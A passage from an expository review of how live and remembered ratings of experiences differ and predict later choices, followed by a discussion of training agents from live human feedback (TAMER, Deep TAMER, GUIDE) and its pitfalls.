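In both studies, the peak had a clear effect on memories of bad feelings but not on memories of good ones. In the telephone study, the end affected only the good ones. The researchers attribute this to people remembering bad moments better. Someone asked about the week's annoyances can easily recall the worst of them, but someone asked about its pleasures remembers less and relies on how the day has been. Scharbert and colleagues also found that the peak affected remembered anxiety more than the end did, although their peak effect on happiness in general doesn't fit the pattern.

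The telephone results need some caution because an evening report is already a memory of the day, so the study tests how people combine remembered days, not moments. People also described their last day and their whole week in the same call and in the same words, so their mood during the call could have affected both answers. But mood should have affected their reports of bad feelings too, and for those the last day had no effect on how they described the week.

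If the worst moments dominate memories of bad feelings, people should remember more bad feelings than they reported at the time, and in the telephone study they did. On a scale from 0 to 4, bad feelings averaged 0.19 in the daily reports and 0.36 in the weekly ones, while good feelings hardly changed (2.74 and 2.77). In the study by Scharbert and colleagues, people asked about the past four weeks overstated their anxiety by 1.2 standard deviations and their happiness by only 0.33. In 2008, Kemp, Burt and Furneaux found a similar gap for vacations, which people rated higher as a whole than they rated the separate days. Peaks can't be the only reason for these gaps, since people also overstated their happiness when the best moment had no detectable influence.

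These findings are a problem for a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant, like the knob in the film study. When the researchers subtracted bad feelings from good ones to get one net score per day, the two studies gave conflicting results. In the app study, people with a higher score on their worst day remembered a better week, with a weight of 0.29. In the telephone study the weight was −0.09, which would mean that a lower score on the worst day went with a slightly better memory of the week. A week with a robot can be both delightful and infuriating, and a single number cannot distinguish such a week from a dull one. Separate questions about what went well and what went badly would keep that information.

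### What the prompts cost

The most visible drawback of repeated prompts is that people stop answering. The percentages for Scharbert and colleagues in this table are the average number of usable answers divided by the number of prompts in four weeks.

| Sample | Prompts | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Scharbert and colleagues, Germany | 4 a day, 4 weeks | 59% |
| Scharbert and colleagues, Poland | 4 a day, 4 weeks | 44% |
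| Scharbert and colleagues, two groups at German universities | 5 a day, 4 weeks | 67% and 59% |
| App study of good and bad feelings | 8 a day, 5 days | 69% |
| Telephone study | 1 call a day, about a week | 92% |

These numbers make the method look better than it is, because Scharbert and colleagues had already removed 89 people with fewer than ten valid answers. In Poland, all the exclusions together reduced the sample from 376 to 278, a loss of about a quarter.

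The table does not show that extra prompts do no harm, because prompt frequency varied along with study length, pay and participants. The university groups, who got the most prompts in the four-week study, also got the most money, 30 euros for complete participation and another 20 for using the Android app. The other groups had a raffle, personal feedback and a donation of one euro to charity. The app study asked for eight answers a day but ended after five days. To measure the effect of one more prompt, researchers would have to assign the number of prompts at random within a single study.

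Some people who do answer aren't paying attention. In the four-week study, five participants admitted to answering carelessly, and 20 rushed through one of the longer questionnaires at under two seconds per question. The researchers also deleted 2,192 sets of answers, under 2 per cent, in which someone gave the same number to all six feelings. The app study deleted 445 for the same reason, or about 7 per cent. The check is sensible, but it can also remove honest answers. A person lying on the sofa may truthfully report feeling not at all active, enthusiastic, proud, upset, nervous or distressed. Deleting such answers removes some of the calmest moments from the mean.

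Reactivity is harder to detect than missing answers. Everyone in the app study and in the study by Scharbert and colleagues answered prompts before looking back, so the prompts may partly explain why memory matched the mean so closely, as in Ariely's vise experiment. The people who estimated their average answer matched the mean most closely, perhaps because some of them remembered their answers rather than how they had felt.

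Scharbert and colleagues suggest that pointing people to concrete situations could make retrospective ratings more accurate when repeated prompts aren't feasible. That may be right, but a question about someone's average answer only works if they have already answered prompts. A robot company that wanted to spare its customers the interruptions would need a different concrete reminder, such as asking about each day in turn.

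### Episodes that don't really end

With experience sampling, researchers can study people outside the laboratory, during ordinary weeks when good and bad events mix and people have other things to do than rate them. But researchers can't control what happens in those weeks. Good news in the last week of a study, for example, may make someone both happier at the last prompt and more satisfied with life in general, even if they give the ending no special weight.

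It's also unclear what counts as the end of an experience in daily life. The end mattered to Fredrickson's new acquaintances only if they didn't expect to meet again. For a participant in a four-week study, day 28 is an ordinary day, whereas a colonoscopy is over when the doctor withdraws the tube. So the weak end effects in daily life don't contradict the stronger correlations in the hospital. A month's trial of a robot is closer to the colonoscopy than to the four-week study if the customer returns the robot, but not if they keep it.

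Studies of daily life also provide almost no evidence about how duration affects retrospective judgments. Everyone in the four-week study lived through roughly four weeks and everyone in the telephone study judged one week, so adding up feelings and averaging them would rank the episodes in the same order. Among the studies discussed here, only the medical one included episodes that varied much in length, and those lasted minutes. No one has tested whether a family that has put up with a mediocre robot for a year judges it more harshly than one that has had it for a month.

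## Whether live ratings or memories better predict later choices

A family might try a household robot for a month and then decide whether to keep it. The manufacturer could predict that decision from the average of the family's live ratings or from an overall judgment given at the end. Which one it uses matters only if the two disagree. Kahneman and colleagues produced a clear disagreement between the two kinds of rating in a laboratory experiment with cold water.

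### Choosing the longer trial

Thirty-two male students went through two trials. In the short one, they held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In the long one, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. The extra 30 seconds still hurt, but less. The order of the trials and the hand used for each varied between students. The students all expected a third trial, and the researchers asked them which of the first two they wanted to repeat.

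During both trials, the students adjusted a row of lights to show their discomfort from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average rating was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, and during the long trial's extra 30 seconds it fell by 2.65 points. The long trial therefore contained all the discomfort of the short one and more. Nobody who wanted to minimise their total discomfort would have chosen to repeat it, but 22 of the 32 students (69 per cent) did. Rating the discomfort live did not cause this preference, because 24 of 37 people (65 per cent) made the same choice when the researchers repeated the experiment without live ratings.

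The live ratings still contained useful information about students' choices. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points during the extra time, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the 11 whose discomfort rose or hardly fell. So the sum of the live ratings wrongly predicted most students' choices, while the change at the end predicted them fairly well. When live ratings fail to predict a choice, the reason may be how researchers combine them.

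The students' memories seemed to predict their choices better. Their comparison of the overall discomfort in the two trials correlated with their choice at 0.80, while the fall in their live ratings correlated with it at 0.38. But they made this comparison after choosing, so some may have adjusted it to justify their choice. They don't seem to have adjusted their judgments of duration, which correlated with their choice at only 0.16. On average, they correctly recalled that the long trial had lasted longer. One student noticed the contradiction and muttered that the choice didn't seem to make much sense.

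### A gentler end to a colonoscopy

These choices came minutes after a brief discomfort. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested whether a gentler ending could influence a medical decision years later. For a random half of their 682 colonoscopy patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Staff opened each patient's assignment envelope only when the instrument had reached its farthest point, so the assignment could not affect the earlier part of the examination. Patients did not know which group they were in.

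| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Live pain, last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Live pain, average (0 to 10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered total discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients remembered the extended procedure as less unpleasant. But in this trial, unlike the cold-water experiment, memories didn't clearly contradict the live ratings. Multiplying average pain by average length gives a total of about 99 for the usual procedure and 97 for the extended one. The extra minutes must have added some discomfort, but procedures varied so much in length that the totals don't show it. Remembered discomfort also correlated more strongly with average live pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44) or pain in the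 last three minutes (0.33).

The difference in return rates could easily be due to chance. The extended procedure raised the odds of returning by an estimated 18 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 13 per cent reduction to a 59 per cent increase. When the researchers controlled for previous colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and its findings, the estimate rose to 41 per cent (2 to 96 per cent). Some adjustment makes sense, because more patients in the usual group than in the extended group had already had a colonoscopy (47 against 41 per cent), and those patients were more likely to return anyway. But a stepwise procedure chose these three factors from a longer list because they predicted return in the same data, and the low end of the adjusted interval is close to no effect.

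A rough calculation suggests that the gentler ending should have only a small effect on return rates. Among patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of the eight experiences, 45 per cent returned, compared with 64 per cent of those who ranked it as the least bad. That is a difference of 19 percentage points over seven places, or about 2.7 points per place. The gentler ending improved the average rank by half a place, so if it affected return only by improving memories, it would raise the return rate by about 1.4 points. The trial was designed to detect a change of 10 points. Among patients who had few other reasons to return, 43 per cent returned after the extended procedure and 32 per cent after the standard one. The change in memory is much too small to explain this 11-point gap, so luck probably contributed.

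Across all patients, both measures of remembered discomfort predicted who returned for another colonoscopy, while none of the live pain measures did so significantly. The researchers took returns from billing records over a median of 5.3 years, so they measured actual behaviour rather than stated intentions. But they did not test whether memory predicted returns significantly better than live pain. About nine in ten patients were also on sedatives or painkillers when they gave their live ratings. Whether someone returns also depends on whether they need another colonoscopy, not only on how unpleasant they found the last one.

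### Predicting the wish for another spring break

In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) compared live and retrospective ratings more directly. They followed 46 American students before, during and after their spring vacations, which lasted eight days on average, and analyzed data from 41 of them.

1. About two weeks before leaving, and again a few days before, the students predicted how much they would enjoy the break and how strongly they would feel five good emotions and five bad ones.
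2. During the break, the handheld computer prompted them at seven random times a day to answer the same questions about the present.
3. Two to four days after the break, and again after four weeks, they answered the questions from memory.
4. About five weeks after the break, they rated from 1 to 7 whether they would take the same vacation again, supposing they hadn't just been there but knew what they now knew.

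The students remembered enjoying the break more than they had reported at the time. They also remembered both their good and bad feelings as stronger. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people forget the neutral stretches between notable events, which would exaggerate both kinds of feeling in memory.

Predicted, live and remembered experience all correlated with the wish to go again, remembered experience most strongly. The researchers then ran separate *path analyses* for overall enjoyment, good feelings and bad feelings, using linked regressions to estimate how much each variable contributes when the others stay the same. In all three analyses, only remembered experience directly predicted the wish to go again.

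This doesn't mean that the vacation itself had no influence. The relevant parts of the analysis are

$$\text{memory} = a \cdot \text{live} + \dots, \qquad \text{wish} = b \cdot \text{memory} + c \cdot \text{live} + \dots$$

Live experience can affect the wish directly, with strength $c$, or through memory, with strength $a \times b$. In the second case, memory *mediates* the effect. Suppose $a$ is 0.7, $b$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0. A student whose live ratings are one standard deviation above average then has a wish 0.42 standard deviations above average, entirely because they remember the break more fondly. Live ratings alone would predict the wish fairly well, but would add nothing once memory is known. If the same holds for self-driving cars, smoother braking will still bring passengers back, because they will remember a better ride.

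Expectations also directly influenced memory. Of two students with the same live ratings, the one who had expected a better break tended to remember a better one. *Do We Really Need a Reason to Indulge?* reports consistent gaps between predicted, actual and remembered feelings. People expect to feel worse about treating themselves as a consolation for poor performance than as a reward for effort, but the feelings they report at the time do not differ.

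### How far the spring-break result goes

With only 41 students, the study could easily have missed a direct effect of live experience. Suppose live and remembered experience correlate at 0.7 and together explain 40 per cent of the variation in the wish. The margin of error on $c$ is then about ±0.35, so a study of this size would miss a true effect of 0.3 more often than detect it. The path analyses show that memory predicted the wish, but they do not show that $c$ is zero.

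Wirtz and colleagues also compared memory with only one summary of the live ratings, their mean. In the cold-water experiment, the change in pain at the end predicted choices when the total didn't. Ratings from the last day of the vacation, or from its worst moment, might have predicted the wish to repeat it better than the mean did. A fair test would compare memory with the best live summary, chosen using data from a separate group of people.

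The timing also favoured memory. The students gave their final recollections about four weeks after the break and stated their wish a week later, so anything that happened in those first four weeks could affect both. For example, a quarrel with a travel companion two weeks after coming home might spoil both the memory and the wish to repeat the trip, but it couldn't change the live ratings. Deciding to go again could also make a student remember the trip more fondly. The results were similar when the researchers included the recollections from a few days after the break, which makes the short gap between the final recollections and the stated wish a less likely explanation.

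These problems matter less to a company that only wants to forecast repeat bookings, because anything that affects both the memory and the booking, including a quarrel, helps the forecast. But a company that wants to know what to improve needs to know whether memory causes the choice.

An experiment could test whether memory affects later choices by changing how people remember an experience after it ends. In *Changing memory of food enjoyment to increase food liking, choice and intake*, Robinson, Blissett and Higgs (2012) asked people to rehearse what they had enjoyed about a food right after eating it. They later remembered enjoying it more than a control group did, although the instruction came too late to affect the taste. With live experience equal in both groups, a later difference in what they chose to eat would be evidence that memory affects choice separately from live experience.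 Researchers could test this with passengers by asking a random half to describe the best part of a ride after getting out, then recording who books again.

Another weakness of the spring-break study, which Wirtz and colleagues acknowledge, is that its outcome was whether students said they would repeat the vacation. A student can say yes without having the money, time and willing friends that another trip requires. "Would you go again?" is also close in meaning to "Did you enjoy it?", so the same students may have answered both questions from a single overall impression.

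### Overall verdicts and remembered scenes

*Memory underpinnings of future intentions* (Stragà, Del Missier and colleagues, 2017) examined which memories people use when deciding, for example, whether to see a film's sequel. They could recall particular scenes and judge from those, or simply remember having liked the film. In the first study, 120 students watched the opening 28 minutes of *Caramel*, a Lebanese comedy-drama. A week later they recalled as many scenes as they could, rated how pleasant each had been, and separately judged the film as a whole. They also said how much they would like to see the rest, a sequel or another film by the same director, how much they would pay to see the whole film, and whether they would recommend it.

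Participants recalled more than eight scenes on average, nearly all accurately, but seem to have hardly used them. The second study instead asked 105 students about films centred on single characters. The analysis covers the 91 who could recall at least one scene with each character. The weights in the table show how strongly each kind of memory predicted what people wanted to see, with the other kind held constant.

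| What people might want to see | Overall judgment of the film | Pleasantness of recalled scenes |
|---|---|---|
| More of the same film, or something like it | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A film about the main character | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| A film about Lili, a funny minor character | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| A film about Jamale, a less popular minor character | 0.32 | 0.29 |

People relied on their overall judgment when it fitted the decision, and also used particular memories when it fitted less well. Remembered scenes influenced decisions about Jamale less than decisions about Lili, possibly because people remembered only about two scenes with Jamale and recalled them less vividly. Similarly, a passenger deciding whether to ride in the car again may rely on an overall judgment, while one deciding whether to let it drive on a snowy night may also think back to how it handled ice. A company that wants to predict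 the second decision should therefore ask how the car handled ice as well as how the whole ride went.

These experiments are better evidence about kinds of memory than about live ratings, because the "online" ratings were mostly memories a few minutes old. In the first study, half the students rated the film every four minutes and half rated it only when the excerpt ended, and the researchers pooled the two groups. In the second study, everyone rated it at the end. Students also gave their overall judgments and stated their intentions in the same session, on similar scales, which probably inflates the link between the two.

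*Memory underpinnings of future intentions* notes that Pedersen, Friman and Kristensson found the same chain, from experience through memory to intention, among users of public transport. Using public transport is more like riding in a self-driving car than taking a vacation or watching a film is.

### Behaviour months later

Oishi and Sullivan (2006) followed 158 people in new dating couples, according to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Oishi & Sullivan (2006)*. Every evening for two weeks, participants answered questions on a website, such as "How was today?", on a scale from 1 to 7. They also judged their happiness retrospectively. Six months later, the researchers checked which couples were still together, a real outcome against which both kinds of rating could be tested.

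Without controls, daily and remembered happiness predicted staying together almost equally well (coefficients of 0.79 and 0.88). Remembered happiness mediated the effect of daily happiness, as it did in the spring-break study. When the researchers controlled for several measures of satisfaction, only remembered happiness still predicted the outcome. But one of those controls was satisfaction with the relationship at the six-month follow-up, which is nearly the outcome itself, so the comparison without controls is easier to interpret. The evening reports were themselves memories of the day. Also, a relationship can end because one partner wants it to, and the other partner's ratings don't predict that.

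In three experiments reported in *Interference of the End*, Shiv, Morewedge and Garbinsky (2014) found that when people choose to eat a food again depends on how much they remember enjoying the end of the last serving, not the beginning. People are full by the last bites, and the memory of those bites interferes with the memory of the first ones. Someone who loved the start of a large portion may therefore wait longer to eat the food again than their average enjoyment would suggest. Only the final part of a record of live ratings would contain the relevant information.

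The best evidence for live ratings comes from exercise. Williams, Dunsiger and colleagues (2008), in *Acute Affective Response to a Moderate-intensity Exercise Stimulus Predicts Physical Activity Participation*, link people's immediate feelings about moderate exercise to how active they were 6 and 12 months later. Other studies also find that feelings during moderate exercise are related to later activity, while feelings shortly afterwards are not. These findings show that a few minutes of live ratings can predict what people do months later. They don't show that live ratings predict better than memories, because relief after a run is a new feeling and not a judgment of the run.

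The exercise research also makes the spring-break result less convincing. Feelings during exercise are almost unrelated to people's stated intentions to exercise, even though they are related to what people later do. A study that measures only intentions can therefore miss how live experience influences behaviour.

These results suggest that memory predicts whether people will want to repeat an experience better than live ratings do, but by an uncertain margin. Memory did better in the colonoscopy trial and in most of the studies of stated wishes. No study here compared how well memory and a well-chosen summary of live ratings predicted what a large group of people later did.

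### Predicting a choice and measuring quality

Even if memories predicted later choices perfectly, they might not be the better measure of how good an episode was. People usually choose based on what they remember, so their choices tend to match their memories whether or not those memories are accurate. A passenger might book another ride because they forgot the worst ten minutes of the last one, but forgetting those minutes doesn't make them any less unpleasant. Deciding which rating measures quality better requires a standard that doesn't come from memory.

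Kahneman and colleagues argue that the students who repeated the long trial made a mistake. None of these students mentioned in their comments any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. The researchers also doubt that, after 60 seconds at 14 °C, any of them would have kept their hand in the slowly warming water if offered a dry towel. On this view, the students disliked the memory of the long trial less and inferred that the trial itself had been less bad. Live ratings avoid this error, and as long as they meet the conditions for adding them up, their total gives a standard that doesn't depend on what people remember. The argument is strongest for pain, since few people see any value in having more of it.

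The best argument for memory is that people live with it much longer than with the experience. Someone may enjoy remembering an eight-day vacation for years, and ratings that stop on the last day leave out that later pleasure. People also may not want every minute to count equally. Gable and Poore (2008) proposed that people's goals in a relationship affect how they combine their good and bad thoughts about it into overall satisfaction. A person who wants closeness might reasonably give one long conversation more weight than several dull evenings. Judging memory against a sum of live ratings would count that weighting as an error, even though it may reflect what the person values.

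This defence is more convincing for vacations than for the cold-water experiment, where nobody seems to have wanted the extra pain for the sake of the memory. But Wirtz and colleagues mention that people in the cold-water research still preferred to repeat the trial they remembered as less painful, even after the researchers had explained the difference. Their preference may be sincere, or an explanation may do little to change a vivid impression.

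Kahneman and colleagues write that if a doctor offered to prolong a procedure with milder pain just to improve the memory of it, most patients would probably refuse. But patients who had been through both versions would probably choose the longer one, and people usually consider a choice based on experience better informed than one based on a description. Kahneman and colleagues leave open which preference a doctor should respect.

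Mogilner and Norton (2018), in *Preferences for experienced versus remembered happiness*, asked 3,351 people to choose between feeling happy during a period and feeling happy when looking back on it. In the first study, 79 per cent chose happiness in the moment for their whole life, and 65 per cent chose it for the next year. People split about evenly for the next day or hour. Those who preferred happy memories often said they treasured them or wanted happiness that lasts.

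Mogilner and Norton also asked American students this question two weeks before spring break. Among those who answered without first seeing a calendar, 74 per cent wanted a break that felt happy at the time. But the students Wirtz and colleagues followed decided whether they would repeat their break mainly by how they remembered it. The two studies used different students, and an abstract preference doesn't settle what is good for someone. Still, the contrast suggests that many people choose by how they remember an experience, even though they would say, if asked, that they care more about how it feels at the time.

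A company that runs self-driving cars may need both kinds of ratings for this reason. To forecast repeat bookings, it should ask passengers to rate rides afterwards, preferably close to when they decide whether to book again and about the kind of trip they are considering. But if it also trains the car to earn high ratings from memory, it should keep checking them against live ratings, because the remembered ratings could still predict bookings accurately even if the car had learned only to end its rides well.

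## Training agents with live per-step feedback

A car could also learn from a passenger's ratings as they arrive. Researchers have mostly tried this kind of training in simple games, where a person watches an agent play and signals approval or disapproval. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) introduced one such method, Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, using the game Tetris. Robot researchers still use it, and *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes it as a way for people with little knowledge of robotics to teach a robot.

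### How TAMER turns key presses into actions

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had trainers watch an agent on a screen and press "p" when they approved of what it had just done and "n" when they disapproved. In Tetris, they could press a key several times to strengthen the signal. The agent never learned from the game's own score. At every step, it went through the same loop:

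1. It added up the key presses since the previous step to get a signal $h$.
2. If $h$ was not zero, it compared $h$ with the signal it had predicted for its last action, and adjusted its predictions to reduce the error.
3. It observed the new state $s$.
4. It predicted the trainer's signal for every available action and took the action with the highest prediction.

If $\hat H(s,a)$ is the predicted signal for action $a$ in state $s$, the agent chooses

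$$\arg\max_{a} \hat H(s,a).$$

TAMER does not plan ahead. It chooses its next action using only the feedback signal it predicts for that action, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone argue that the trainer has already considered the consequences. For example, a trainer who disapproves of a turn because it leads into roadworks has planned ahead for the agent.

TAMER can fail if trainers report only how each moment feels. In the earlier example of the two roads, an agent trained on a passenger's comfort would take the back road because its first minute is smoother, although the whole trip is worse.

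TAMER also has an advantage over methods that add up ratings, because only the ranking of the actions matters. A trainer whose ratings are all twice as large as another's can therefore produce the same agent. Adding a constant to every rating doesn't change the ranking either.

The agent skips the update when $h$ is zero because a silent trainer may have looked away or finished training. It therefore learns nothing from a trainer who stays silent to show that everything is fine.

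Most learning agents occasionally try a random action to see whether it is better. Knox and Stone found that TAMER agents usually didn't need to. Suppose an agent predicts feedback of 0.4 for turning left and 0.1 for turning right. It keeps turning left until the trainer's disapproval lowers that prediction below 0.1, and then it tries turning right. But if the trainer is content with turning left and doesn't know that turning right is better, the agent may never find out.

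An agent that plans ahead needs to predict signals for places it hasn't reached, but a trainer can only judge what the agent has done. In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) added planning to TAMER in a small maze where the best route took 19 moves. Without a demonstration, 75 to 82 per cent of the signals were negative, depending on how far ahead the agent looked. Showing the agent one route first reduced the number of signals it needed and lowered the negative share to between 61 and 72 per cent. One of the researchers trained every agent, so the numbers may not hold for other trainers.

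### Which step the trainer meant

In Tetris, each action was the final placement of a piece and took more than a second, so the trainers had time to judge one placement while the next piece was falling. In a faster task, several steps pass before the trainer can press a key.

Knox and Stone deal with this by assuming that each signal is about a single step and working out how likely each recent step is to be the one. They start with a probability density $f$ over the trainer's delay. If a step began $b$ seconds before the key press and ended $e$ seconds before it, its *credit* is

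$$c = \int_{e}^{b} f(x)\,dx,$$

which is the probability that the delay falls within that step.

Suppose each step lasts 0.2 seconds and the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The density is then 1/0.6 in that range and 0 outside it. If the trainer presses the key just as a step ends, the credits are as follows.

| When the step happened (seconds before the press) | Credit |
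|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0 |

If the same press comes 0.1 seconds later, the boundaries no longer line up. The latest complete step now covers delays from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds and gets a credit of 1/6. The two before it still get 1/3 each, and the one before those gets the remaining 1/6.

The density is always 0 for delays below 0.2 seconds, because Knox and Stone assume that nobody can react faster. But a trainer who expects a mistake may press the key before it happens, and the feedback is then credited to earlier steps instead. Knox and Stone therefore told trainers not to give feedback on an action they anticipated but had not yet seen.

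Researchers have used the credits in several ways. The original TAMER averages its predictions for the candidate steps, weighted by credit, and compares that average with the signal. Suppose the predictions for the three steps above are −1, 1 and 3, and the trainer's signal is 1. The average is also 1, so the agent changes nothing. Deep TAMER, the 2017 successor, compares the signal with each prediction separately, so it would raise the first prediction and lower the third. This better fits the assumption that the signal has a single target. If each step is equally likely to be the target, there is a two-in-three chance that the target is the first or third step, whose squared error is 4, and a one-in-three chance that it is the second, whose error is 0. The drawback is that a signal meant for a bad step also lowers the prediction for a good step next to it, until later signals correct it.

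Li and colleagues instead divide the value of each press among the steps it might refer to. A press worth 1 adds 1/3 to the target for each of the three steps, and a step's target is the sum of its shares from all presses. Several quick presses therefore have a much larger effect than one.

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports that it is unclear which delay density works best, that the question is largely unexplored, and that many researchers use a uniform density. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), which studies the tone of a person's voice as feedback, uses a gamma density that Knox and Stone had given as an example. This density peaks at a fraction of a second and then falls quickly.

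### A fast start and a low ceiling

Nine people trained Tetris agents, and Knox and Stone report the results of each trainer's third attempt. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. Another method that updated its predictions as it played had reached 5 lines by then and needed about 120 games to reach 50. But the best programs that learned without a trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, though they learned nothing in their first hundred games or more. Most trainers gave up by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

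The other task was Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb out. Each step took about 0.15 seconds, so the agent had to divide credit for feedback among several steps. It assumed that the feedback delay was uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. Nineteen people trained three agents each, the first for practice. On average, these agents did better than a standard learner tuned for 20 episodes over the first five episodes, and about equally well afterwards. The five best trainers' agents stayed ahead of the standard learner, while the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than it. The four trainers with no background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen.

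The comparison counts only the agent's experience, not the trainers' practice sessions or the time the Mountain Car trainers spent driving the car themselves until they knew what a nearly perfect run looked like. An owner teaching a household robot may have no such preparation.

The Tetris instructions also suggested that trainers disapprove of anything related to an unwanted habit and heavily reward a wanted action when it finally appeared. The same placement could therefore earn one press or five, depending on what the agent had been doing before. That may be good teaching, but adding up the presses would not measure how well the agent had played.

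### Deep TAMER and the falling pins

The original TAMER predicted feedback signals with a linear formula over features chosen by a programmer. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the formula with a neural network that could learn from screen images. They tested it on Atari bowling, where an agent positions itself, releases the ball and can curve it once on its way to the pins.

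Two changes made it possible to train the network within minutes. First, the researchers trained part of it in advance, without any feedback, to compress two screen images (51,200 numbers in total) into 100 numbers. Only a small network that took these 100 numbers as input had to learn from the trainer. Second, the agent stored every signal and kept learning from it. Trainers gave a signal about once every 25 steps, but the agent updated from stored signals every 10 steps. A 15-minute session yielded about a thousand signals, and the agent could use each one many times.

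Nine trainers played two games and practised giving feedback for ten minutes. Each then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. After about 7 minutes, the agents' average score passed the trainers' average. By the end, six of the nine trainers had an agent that played better than they did. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images in that time, and neither did two leading reinforcement learning methods that used only the game's score.

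These results are from 2017, so they are weak evidence of what agents can do now. They also come from a single game, and playing it twice gives only a rough measure of a person's skill. But they show that people can train an agent to do a task better than they can, since recognising a good roll is easier than producing one.

Warnell and colleagues also compared two assumptions about feedback delay. Nine people trained agents that used a uniform density from about 0.2 to 4 seconds, and eight trained agents that used the gamma density. The agents with the uniform density did better, probably because trainers tended to wait and see how many pins fell. Their signals came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The uniform density gives just over half of the credit to actions 2 to 4 seconds before a signal, whereas the gamma density gives them about 1 per cent or less. An agent using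 the gamma density would have credited most of the praise for a strike to what it was doing while the pins fell.

The game ran at about 20 steps per second, so the uniform density divides each signal among some 76 steps, most of them irrelevant. The agent has to find the relevant steps by comparing many rolls, much as a learner with only episode scores compares episodes. The trainers pressed keys while the game was running, but many were judging the outcome of a whole roll, so giving people a live control does not guarantee that they will judge single steps.

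A trainer who waits to see how many pins fall before giving feedback also rewards luck, because a poor throw that happens to knock down nine pins gets approval. The rater in the tunnel example does the same by judging results rather than decisions.

### GUIDE and a signal at every step

In *GUIDE*, the hovering pointer gives the agent a value even when the trainer has no new feedback. The researchers argue that hovering interrupts people less than clicking and can express more than good, neutral or bad. They assume a constant delay and correct for it by shifting the values back 2 seconds in a bowling game and 1 second in two maze games, based on their own trials.

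The agent then adds the trainer's value to the reward from the game,

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{game}},$$

and a standard reinforcement learning method called DDPG maximises the discounted sum, with a discount factor of 0.99. *GUIDE* thus treats the trainer's signal as a reward, whereas TAMER treats it as a finished verdict on the action. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places TAMER among the methods that replace the task's reward, and contrasts it with COACH, which uses feedback to adjust the policy.

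The same pointer movements can therefore lead to different behaviour, depending on what the trainer means by them. The table applies both rules to the two-road example and to the example of the robot that can deliver hot coffee at once or take a detour. It leaves out any reward from the task itself.

| What the trainer reports | Choosing the highest signal now (TAMER) | Maximising the sum of signals (*GUIDE*) |
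|---|---|---|
| How comfortable this moment is | Takes the back road, which is worse overall | Takes the main road |
| How well things will turn out from here | Delivers hot coffee | Takes the detour with lukewarm coffee |
| How the action compares with the best one available | Chooses correctly in both | Chooses correctly in both |

Comfort ratings suit a learner that sums feedback over time, while forecasts suit a learner that uses each value without summing. *GUIDE* asked participants only to assess how well the agent was doing, so they could have been giving comfort ratings, forecasts or something else.

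Adding the two rewards also brings back the problem of the neutral point. In the maze games, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching its target. The pointer's values run from −1 to 1, so a trainer who holds it at the top cancels the step penalty. An agent that reaches the target in 10 steps and one that takes 20 would then both score 10 points, and only the discount factor would favour the faster one. In a task without a time penalty, steady approval could even teach an agent to go round in circles.

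Once the trainer leaves, a second neural network supplies the values, having been trained to predict the trainer's values from the agent's states and actions. This assumes that the same behaviour always gets the same value. If a trainer rates a turn 0.6 early on and −0.2 once the agent has improved, the network will tend to predict about 0.2, which reflects neither standard. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but they didn't test it. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, found very different values for similar behaviour in the *GUIDE* recordings, and replaced the raw values with comparisons between nearby moments.

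### What fifty trainers achieved

Most earlier studies had fewer than ten trainers, often including the method's designers. *GUIDE* recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithm or the tasks and paid them 20 dollars per session. Besides bowling, the agents had to find a treasure in a partly visible maze and catch a fleeing opponent. Trainers gave feedback for 10 minutes, and the agents then continued training for another 10 with the network giving feedback in the trainer's place.

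The researchers compared *GUIDE* with two standard methods, DDPG and SAC, which learned only from the game's rewards, and with an updated version of Deep TAMER. In the mazes, *GUIDE* agents had a success rate up to 30 per cent higher than DDPG alone and reached the standard methods' level in half the time. In bowling, all the methods performed about equally well.

Much of the benefit in the mazes may have come from encouraging exploration. After two minutes of feedback, *GUIDE* agents were uncovering the treasure maze faster than DDPG agents, though the gap closed later in training. The researchers also wrote a formula that rewarded the agent for exploring until the target came into view, and for getting closer after that. They treated its results as an upper limit, and the best trainers' agents came close to it. So in these games, a programmer could replace the trainer with a short formula.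 Human feedback would be more useful in tasks where nobody knows how to write such a formula, but it is harder to test there because there is no score to check it against.

*GUIDE* also beat the updated Deep TAMER in the mazes, by up to 40 percentage points averaged over all 50 trainers. This doesn't show that a continuous pointer is better than separate clicks, because the *GUIDE* agents also received the game's rewards, planned ahead and used a different correction for delay. To isolate the effect of the pointer, researchers would have to train the same learner with each kind of signal and keep everything else the same.

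### Better trainers, better agents

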